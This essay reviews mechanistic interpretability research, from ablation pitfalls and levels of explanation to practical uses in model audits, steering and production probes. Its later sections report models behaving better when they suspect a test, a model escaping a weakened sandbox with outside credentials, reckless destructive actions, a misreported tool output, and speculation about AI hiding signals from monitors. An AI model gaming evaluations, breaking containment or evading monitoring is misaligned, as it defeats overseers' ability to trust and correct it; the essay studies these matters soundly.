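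One cause is LayerNorm, a step just before the output that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream has a length of 10, of which 6 points towards the right answer, so the rescaled score is $6/10 = 0.6$. A head supplies 3 of the 6. If the scaling stayed the same, removing the head would lower the score to 0.3. But removing it also shortens the stream, say to 8, so the score is $3/8 = 0.375$. The loss is a quarter smaller than expected, although no other component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that contribute through "Anti-Erasure". These neurons seem to cancel part of the head's output normally, and to cancel less of it when the head is missing.

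*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents the songbird and the language model side by side. In both cases, the effect of an intervention depends on the altered part and on how the rest of the system responds. But sudden silencing made Nif look more important for the song than it was, while self-repair makes an attention head look less important than it is.

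Ablation can mislead in a language model as it did in the songbird. If an attention head outputs the value 5 on every input, and later components need that value to work properly, zero ablation would ruin the model's answers. This might suggest that the head does something essential for the task. Mean ablation would change nothing, because the head's mean output is also 5. The head is permissive, since its output carries no information about the input.

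### Four levels of explanation

Even a part that carries information is only a piece of an explanation. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi, Poeppel and Roig criticise many interpretability studies for stopping once they find the components that affect a behaviour. They adapt a scheme that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed in 1976 for describing information-processing systems at four levels. The paper's running example is factual recall, as when a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

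They start with the computational problem, which states what the system does and why. A fact is a triple $(S, R, A)$ of a subject, a relation and an attribute, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of facts about some domain. The input is an incomplete fact $(S, R, \bot)$, where $\bot$ marks the gap, and the output must be a completed fact that belongs to $\mathcal{D}$. For (France, capital, $\bot$), the output is (France, capital, Paris). The "why" is that people who use a chatbot expect true answers.

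Defining the problem this way shows what the explanation covers. The definition does not cover a subject with no matching fact in $\mathcal{D}$, such as an invented country, so it would have to be extended before it could help explain why models make things up. It also separates a capacity from the behaviour that seems to reveal it. A model that answered "Paris" to every question about France would get this prompt right without recalling the fact.

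The algorithm is the series of steps that solves the problem. Vilas and colleagues take theirs from earlier research on language models. It raises the scores of attributes associated with the subject, with the relation, and with the two together, then adds up the scores and picks the highest. With invented numbers, it might work like this:

| Source of the score | Paris | Lyon | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
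| France | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Capital | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France and capital together | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Another algorithm could look up "France, capital" in a single step. It would give the same answer without first raising the scores of Lyon and Berlin. Researchers can therefore tell the two algorithms apart by looking inside the model.

Next come the primitive operations, the basic building blocks of the algorithm. For the step that raises scores, Vilas and colleagues propose a key–value memory. Each key $k_i$ detects a pattern in the input, and the value $v_i$ paired with it adds associated information. For an input $x$, the memory's output is

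$$\sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i,$$

where $f$ converts the strength of each match into a weight. A key that responds to "France" might have a value that promotes Paris, Lyon and other things connected with France. Researchers have found systems of this kind in transformers for different tasks and types of data, which makes the proposal more credible than one invented for factual recall.

The last level, implementation, is about which parts of the network carry out the primitives. Both attention and MLP layers can do this. In an MLP layer, the first set of weights acts as the keys and the second set as the values. One hypothesis is that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve a subject's attributes at the tokens that name the subject. If so, some keys in those layers should respond strongly to "France", and their paired values should promote French attributes.

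Vilas and colleagues want researchers to test such hypotheses severely, using tests that a false hypothesis would probably fail. At a minimum, the prediction should fail for an untrained model. The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues studied would not meet this standard, because they could match an algorithm even to networks with random weights.

The levels are supposed to constrain one another. Vilas and colleagues give the example of speech. Neuroscientists had long known where the brain's speech circuits were, but they understood the parts better only after proposing the computational steps involved. By this standard, a circuit found by ACDC is an incomplete description at the level of implementation. Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small goes further because it also describes an algorithm and assigns its steps to attention heads.

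A researcher can fill in the levels without explaining anything. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that anyone can call a network's activations its representations and the calculation from input to output its algorithm. Both labels are accurate, but applying them doesn't explain what the activations represent or what the calculation does with them.

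### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Factual recall also shows how a location can mislead. According to Vilas and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that finding a component that carries factual information doesn't mean that intervening on it will edit the fact effectively. Earlier experiments on GPT models had located factual information in the middle MLP layers, so editing those layers had seemed the obvious way to change a fact.

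Earlier researchers often confirmed a location by editing the model there and checking that its behaviour changed. Hase and colleagues call this check reasonable but incomplete. It doesn't show whether edits work better where the evidence for the location is stronger, whether the edit has to be made there, or whether editing elsewhere would work better.

A simple example shows how this mismatch can arise. Suppose information about Paris enters the residual stream at layer 10 and later layers pass it on to the output. Patching layer 10 changes the answer because the later layers depend on it. But an engineer who wants the model to say "Lyon" could also edit layer 20 so that it outweighs the information from layer 10. The patching experiment would correctly identify the path the information takes but would still be a poor guide to the best place to edit.

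Vilas and colleagues suggest instead that researchers may have assigned the wrong operation to the MLP layers because nobody had spelled out step by step how the model recalls a fact. They think a fuller account might have predicted the result of the edits. This is plausible but untested, and the problem would remain if several edits could produce the same answer.

### The case for starting from the parts

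The four-level scheme encourages researchers to define the problem early, which some people think is a mistake. Chris Olah, who led the work on InceptionV1, has argued for studying models without prior theories, by taking them apart into the smallest possible elements and working upwards. He worries that a researcher who looks for a familiar concept may seem to find it when the network is doing something else. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki similarly argues that most of our words for behaviour are older than neuroscience, so there is little guarantee that they match particular brain mechanisms.

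*Meeting the brain on its own terms* supports this view with an example from genetics. Biologists first defined genes as DNA that codes for protein, which makes up only about 1% of the human genome. Mapping the other 99% revealed elements that were more important than they had expected. A complete map of the brain might likewise reveal patterns that no existing theory of cognition would lead researchers to look for.

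The microprocessor study partly supports this defence. Jonas and Kording chose the categories themselves when they asked which transistors each game needed, and games are not units of the chip's design. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition features also support it, since few people would have guessed that the model had a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

Vilas and colleagues answer that bottom-up researchers have assumptions too. They must choose which components to study, how to disturb them and which behaviours to record, and a person usually interprets the results. Many assumed that single neurons were the right unit until superposition gave them reason to doubt it. Unstated assumptions are harder to test. Bottom-up work also tends to begin with small problems in small networks, and may not scale. Vilas and colleagues cite the disappointments of brain mapping as a warning,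 and recommend working top-down and bottom-up at the same time.

This is a good answer to anyone who claims to have no theory, but the defence only needs wrong assumptions about parts to be easier to notice than wrong assumptions about concepts. The history of single neurons is some evidence that they are, because researchers learned by studying neurons that a neuron can have several meanings. But someone studying the chip purely from the bottom up might take a very long time to arrive at the idea of an adder.

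### Relevance, role and organisation

Hu and colleagues divide the move from locating a circuit to explaining behaviour into smaller steps. A component has *causal relevance* if changing it changes the behaviour. Its *causal role* is the operation it performs. *Organisation* is how the roles of different components depend on one another. Each needs its own evidence, and an ablation usually provides only evidence of causal relevance.

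To establish a component's role, a researcher has to say what operation it performs and predict which later quantities should change when she disturbs it and which should not. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of experiment when they tested whether a signal carried a name's position or its identity.

An experiment on mice illustrates evidence of organisation. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in an area on both sides of its brain predicts which movement it will make. Each side might hold the plan by itself or depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern had not returned by the end of the wait. Hu and colleagues conclude that either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

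The eye-movement system has a similar redundancy. Two regions can each trigger rapid eye movements, and *Methods matter* reports that an animal soon recovers from permanent damage to either one but not from damage to both. Experiments on single components would also miss this kind of redundancy in a language model.

Hu and colleagues add that the choice of component is itself a hypothesis. Neuroscientists once hoped that single cells that respond to faces would help explain how we recognise objects, and later turned to patterns across many cells and how those patterns change over time. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, researchers excluded every cell that was selective for particular features of the task and could still read those features from the remaining cells. If a language model spreads information in the same way, a small circuit may affect a behaviour without containing most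 of the computation behind it.

These principles are sensible, but Hu and colleagues illustrate them with past research and don't test whether people who follow them reach better explanations.

### From models to minds

Many cognitive scientists want to understand language models because of what they might reveal about people. Even a complete explanation of a model would require a further inference to support conclusions about people. Hu and colleagues say that a mechanism found in a model is at first only a source of hypotheses about the world outside it, because the model may have learned to reproduce its training data by a different process from the one that generated the data. Behavioural experiments, new datasets or direct measurements are needed to test whether the mechanism also exists elsewhere. Their argument concerns scientific subjects in general, and it clearly applies to minds.

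Serre and Pavlick give an example of a hypothesis that scientists could test in this way. Adding one "antonym" vector to a language model's activations turns many different words into their opposites. If human concepts have a similar structure, simple arithmetic on patterns of brain activity should recover relations between meanings. Let $b(w)$ be the pattern that a person's brain produces in response to the word $w$. One would then expect that

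$$b(\text{bad}) - b(\text{good}) \approx b(\text{cold}) - b(\text{hot}).$$

Neuroscientists could look for this with brain scans or electrodes, and they wouldn't need the language model to interpret the result. A positive result would be evidence about how people represent meanings, but it would provide little evidence about circuits, because a brain and a transformer could arrange concepts in the same way while computing them differently.

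Serre and Pavlick doubt that larger models will come to share the brain's mechanisms just by predicting better. Evolution and development shaped the brain under constraints that don't apply to a language model, and the two researchers suggest building some of those constraints into models used for brain science. If the antonym test failed, the account of the language model could still be correct, but neuroscientists would have to look for a different account of how people represent opposites.

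## Records of practical use: what safety, engineering and science have drawn from circuits

Neuroscientists could look for the antonym pattern in people's brains without tracing a circuit, and other uses of interpretability may not need one either. The record of practical use is a direct test of the claim that important uses of networks depend on finding circuits. A use might require a circuit, only a feature or a probe (a small classifier trained to detect something in a model's activations), or nothing beyond the model's behaviour.

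### System cards and audits

When AI companies release a major new model, they usually publish a system card that describes its abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes several investigations of the model's internals. The team used attribution graphs, features from a sparse autoencoder, and steering. They also used an *activation oracle*, a copy of the model trained to take activations as input and describe in words what they represent.

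| Question about Opus 4.6 | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it misreport a tool's output? | Attribution graph | It used an answer it had already worked out |
| Why did early versions answer some English messages in other languages? | Activation oracle, features | They had inferred that the user's native language was not English |
| Which training tasks make it suspect a test? | Features | Suspicion in about one transcript in 1,000, including in a task meant to discourage sycophancy |
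| Does it behave worse when it is less aware of being tested? | Steering | Somewhat, in one set of tests |
| Does it hide its knowledge of biology? | Steering | No sign of this |
| What did the later stages of training change? | Features | Nothing particularly concerning |

Only the first question required circuit analysis. In that test, a tool gave the model the wrong answer to a maths problem, 492 instead of 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the team investigated whether the model meant to deceive. The attribution graph showed two competing routes, one carrying an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output and the other an "ends in 91" feature from an answer the model had already computed while reading the question. The second route determined what the model reported. Anthropic concluded that the model had relied on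 its own earlier calculation and had not intended to deceive.

The graph gave a better account than the features alone, but it doesn't settle everything. Deception features became active after the model wrote "491", and the activation oracle described the model at that point as giving a deceptive response. The team interprets this as the model recognising the discrepancy after it had already given the number. A behavioural experiment could have tested part of this account. If the model reported the tool's output correctly on problems too hard to solve in advance, that would be evidence that its own earlier answer had caused the misreport. But someone would first have had to think of that explanation, which the graph suggested.

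None of this changed the decision to release the model. Anthropic found that a few kinds of misbehaviour had increased, but not enough to affect its assessment.

The steering experiments addressed the now common problem that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

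The method is simple. Researchers record the activations $a$ on a prompt that indicates a test and on a similar prompt that doesn't, take the difference, and subtract a multiple of it while the model works on something else:

$$v = a(\text{test}) - a(\text{no test}), \qquad a' = a - \alpha v.$$

For Opus 4.6, the team scaled the vectors so that $\alpha = 1$ matched the average size of an activation in the middle layer. They used $\alpha = 0.1$, roughly the largest value that didn't make the model's output degenerate. They tried four vectors and control vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. One of the four vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, mainly by making the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions. In separate tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime,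 misbehaviour stayed near zero.

Anthropic suggests two explanations for the increase. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. In the second case, steering weakened a safeguard that would also operate in real use. The good results on blackmail are uncertain too, because the activation oracle still found signs of unspoken awareness in many of the steered transcripts. *SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of steering's reliability, reports failed checks and effects that vary between models, and avoids presenting steering as a safety guarantee.

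Anthropic continued to use these methods on later models. In April 2026, when it suppressed Opus 4.7's awareness of being tested, deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier model. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but released the model. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. It would be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the model was merely careless, but Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

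Audits of models with planted flaws are a better way to compare methods, because the organisers know what the flaws are. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively, though this doesn't show that they needed the tools. *AuditBench*, a 2026 benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviours they don't disclose when asked, tested an automated investigator with different sets of tools. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only varied the prompts.

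### A probe in production

Google DeepMind has put an interpretability tool into a product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The company's usual alternative is to have a second language model read every request. A probe is cheaper because it reads activations that Gemini computes anyway. The best probes were about as accurate as a classifier based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

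The main difficulty was long prompts. A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a prompt contains ten harmful tokens that score 5 each, its harmless tokens score −1 each, and any average above 0 raises an alarm. If the prompt has 20 tokens, the average is $(50 - 10)/20 = 2$, and the probe detects the attack. If it has 1,000 tokens, the average is $(50 - 990)/1000 = -0.94$, and the probe misses it. One of the new designs uses the highest token score instead, which is 5 in both cases. This avoids training on long prompts, which would have cost more than ten times as much.

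Kramár and colleagues also combined probes with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system uses the probe's classification if the score is very high or very low, and sends the other cases to Flash. With 8% of requests going to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probes don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting their prompts.

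This is the clearest case of work on a model's internals changing what a company did. The work required labelled examples and a small classifier, but it did not require knowing how Gemini computes the activations that the classifier uses as input.

### Editing, steering and pruning against simpler methods

Circuits have a mixed record in model editing. Hase and colleagues found that the place where a fact seems to be stored is a poor guide to where to edit it. In a later study, Phillip Guo and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had more success when they chose components by what they do rather than by the size of their effect on the output. Edits to the layers where a model looks up a fact held up better when someone rephrased the question or tried to retrain the model on the old fact.

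The usual alternative to steering a model is to give it a written instruction. *AxBench*, a 2025 comparison by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, tested ways of making two Gemma models bring a given concept into their answers. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and features from sparse autoencoders were not competitive. The Google DeepMind team draws a similar lesson from the work on Sonnet 4.5, where the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts. But prompting can't always replace steering, because an instruction saying there is no test may not stop a model from treating the situation as one, and it is hard to write test scenarios realistic enough to pass for real use.

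The same team had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this expectation was mostly wrong, and that results on removing knowledge from models were similarly poor. The features were more useful for discovering things researchers hadn't thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

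Pruning has advanced without circuits. The simplest method deletes the smallest weights. Mingjie Sun and colleagues proposed a slightly better rule in 2023, which multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the activation it acts on and deletes the weights with the lowest products. They removed half of the weights of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and measured perplexity, where a lower number means better predictions of text:

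| Version of the model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.68 |
| Half removed, by weight size | 17.29 |
| Half removed, by weight size times activation size | 7.26 |

The better rule uses information from inside the network, but it doesn't identify what any weight is for.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is more favourable about engineering, arguing that interpretability has already led to better models. His examples go back to 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of analysing an image classifier to find a better one. His most relevant example for circuits is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. He credits its discovery with improving state space models, an alternative to transformers. Once engineers knew what this mechanism does in transformers, they could test for the same ability in state space models and build it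 in, without having to find every component involved.

Potts counts any careful study of how networks learn and behave as interpretability, including the analysis behind better ways of encoding word order. By that definition, it would be surprising if interpretability had not helped. It is much harder to find cases where a circuit search led to an improved product.

### What scientists have learned

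In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Greta Tuckute and colleagues scanned five people while they read 1,000 sentences. They then fitted a linear model, a kind of probe, that used GPT-2 XL's activations to predict how strongly the brain's language areas would respond to a sentence. They searched a large collection of text for sentences that should produce very strong or very weak responses, and showed these to new participants. As predicted, ordinary sentences such as "We were sitting on the couch" produced weak responses, and unusual ones produced stronger responses.

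The researchers in this experiment predicted activity in the human brain, and controlled it to a degree, without identifying a circuit in the model or the brain. They analysed the sentences and found that the language areas' responses depend most on how surprising and how well formed a sentence is. The study doesn't explain how those areas produce their responses, and explaining that could still require a circuit.

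In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract knowledge from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. They looked for concepts, represented as directions in its activations, that separate the lines of play it chose from ones it considered and rejected. They kept a concept only if it seemed new compared with human games and if another version of the program could learn it from examples. Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on these concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four did better on a new set of puzzles.

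With four players, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. Even so, the result is evidence that a network's knowledge is not too alien for people to learn. The grandmasters learned from examples, and nobody traced how AlphaZero computes the concepts. They are also among the best players in the world, so other people might not be able to learn the concepts.

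Interpretability has led to some smaller discoveries in biology. Amodei points out that AI can predict DNA and protein sequence data well without giving biologists much insight, and he sees interpretability as a way to provide it. In *InterPLM*, Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a language model for proteins. In a single layer, they found up to 2,548 features that matched known biological concepts, compared with at most 46 neurons. Some features also pointed to gaps in a protein database. One that responds to a known motif was active on a protein whose entry didn't list the motif, and another database confirmed that it was there. This finding, which again came from a feature rather than a circuit, was new information about the protein, although the motif itself was already known.

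### The dispute over priorities

Researchers disagree about how much effort circuits deserve, partly because of this record. In the best-known case for urgency, Amodei argues that people can't confidently predict or rule out deception in systems whose workings they don't understand. He compares the goal to an MRI scan that would reveal most of a model's problems, and was willing to bet that interpretability would reach this goal within five to ten years. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so the science might come too late. He therefore wanted more investment, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips to gain time.

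Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. This was ambitious, judging by Amodei's figures. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, while he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Interpretability has since become a regular part of Anthropic's testing. But its system cards mostly describe investigations of behaviours that someone had already noticed or suspected, and detecting most problems would also require finding ones nobody had suspected.

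Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied to Amodei's essay a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation at a time. If a paragraph were enough to describe the model, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

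This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against expecting a short explanation of a single answer. The explanation of why Opus 4.6 wrote "491" fits into two sentences, and it doesn't need to cover everything else the model can do. However, it does little to explain the next strange answer, which is roughly the point about rare cases.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also review five lines of research and call the returns "roughly nonexistent". Only one of the five, the study of how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, is about a circuit. Another, saliency maps, concerns which parts of an input matter. The uses described above make this verdict look too harsh now, but they fit quite well with the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, representation engineering, which means reading and changing patterns spread across many neurons. Steering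 vectors and most probes belong in that category.

Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind has given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. It now chooses problems that bear on safety, starts with the simplest method that might work, and tests its progress on measurable tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, competing to reproduce activations more accurately with fewer features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes this as a tactical mistake, because nobody knew what a given amount of error meant in practice. It also lists obstacles to full understanding, including self-repair and the many-step tasks that models now perform.

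The team still considers ambitious work worth doing as one bet among several. In the summary of an interview with Nanda, Wiblin writes more bluntly that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead". The Gemini probes are an example of the new approach. Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who earlier led the work on ACDC, are among their authors.

Critics worry that the new approach will miss discoveries that nobody could have planned. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability by its effect on a chosen downstream measure. The Google DeepMind team does allow curiosity-driven research, but aims to limit each exploration to two weeks, a short time for a discovery like Newton's or Darwin's, before looking for a task that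 would validate it.

Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the pursuit of full understanding by comparing it to using a debugger. A programmer can find a fault by making a program print messages as it runs, but each message gives only a little information. With a debugger, which shows the program's internal state, she may notice several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that future AI will probably be very different from current models, and that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

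He thinks this research can measure its progress too. One test replaces a feature's real activations with ones predicted from a written explanation, then checks whether the model still performs well. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones. He admits this creates a bad incentive, because a more rigorous result can look less impressive than an older, looser one. Progress since then has been confined to small models. *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 post, presented models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted.

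Potts shares Gao's optimism about the long run. He answers skeptics that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. He is much less confident about safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuits played no part in either. In August 2025, Potts wrote that he still had no safety success story to point to, and suggested that the field diversify away from safety.

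Interpretability now has better examples of practical use. Steering Sonnet 4.5 exposed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed, and probes now help protect Gemini. Someone sceptical about circuits in particular could accept both examples and remain sceptical.

### When behaviour misleads

Defenders of circuits can reply that we should expect modest uses today, because circuits will matter most when behaviour can't be trusted. Amodei compares questioning a model about deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answers may be informative but are obviously unreliable. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) takes a similar view, as its title indicates.

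Evidence that a model's behaviour can mislead has grown stronger. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for dangerous tendencies, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the model so often said it was being evaluated. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* warns that reading a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and that evaluator models from the same family may miss the same problems.

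Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a more recent example. Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running software, and gave it tasks, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of these scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said it suspected it was being evaluated more often than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement could be real and some could come from the model recognising the test, and we can't tell from the percentages alone how much comes from each.

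This is a strong reason to look inside models, but it supports circuits only if probes and steering aren't enough. One argument that they aren't is that a company might train a model until a warning signal disappears, and the model could learn to hide the signal while keeping the behaviour. A commenter on Gao's post argues that a full understanding would be harder to evade and would help engineers correct the cause. Another fears that an AI could encrypt its thoughts, leaving pragmatic methods nothing to read. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has shown that circuits would survive this kind of training better than probes do. Attribution graphs already work poorly on unusual inputs, such as the scrambled request that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused.

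Circuits have a clearer advantage when researchers know that a representation matters but not why. Steering showed that awareness of being tested affects how Opus 4.6 responds to misuse, but not whether the model refuses because someone might be watching or because suspecting a test helps it notice that a request is harmful. The model might cooperate with the same request in private in the first case, but probably wouldn't in the second. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to trace the path from the representation of a test to the refusal and check whether it passes through a representation of harm.
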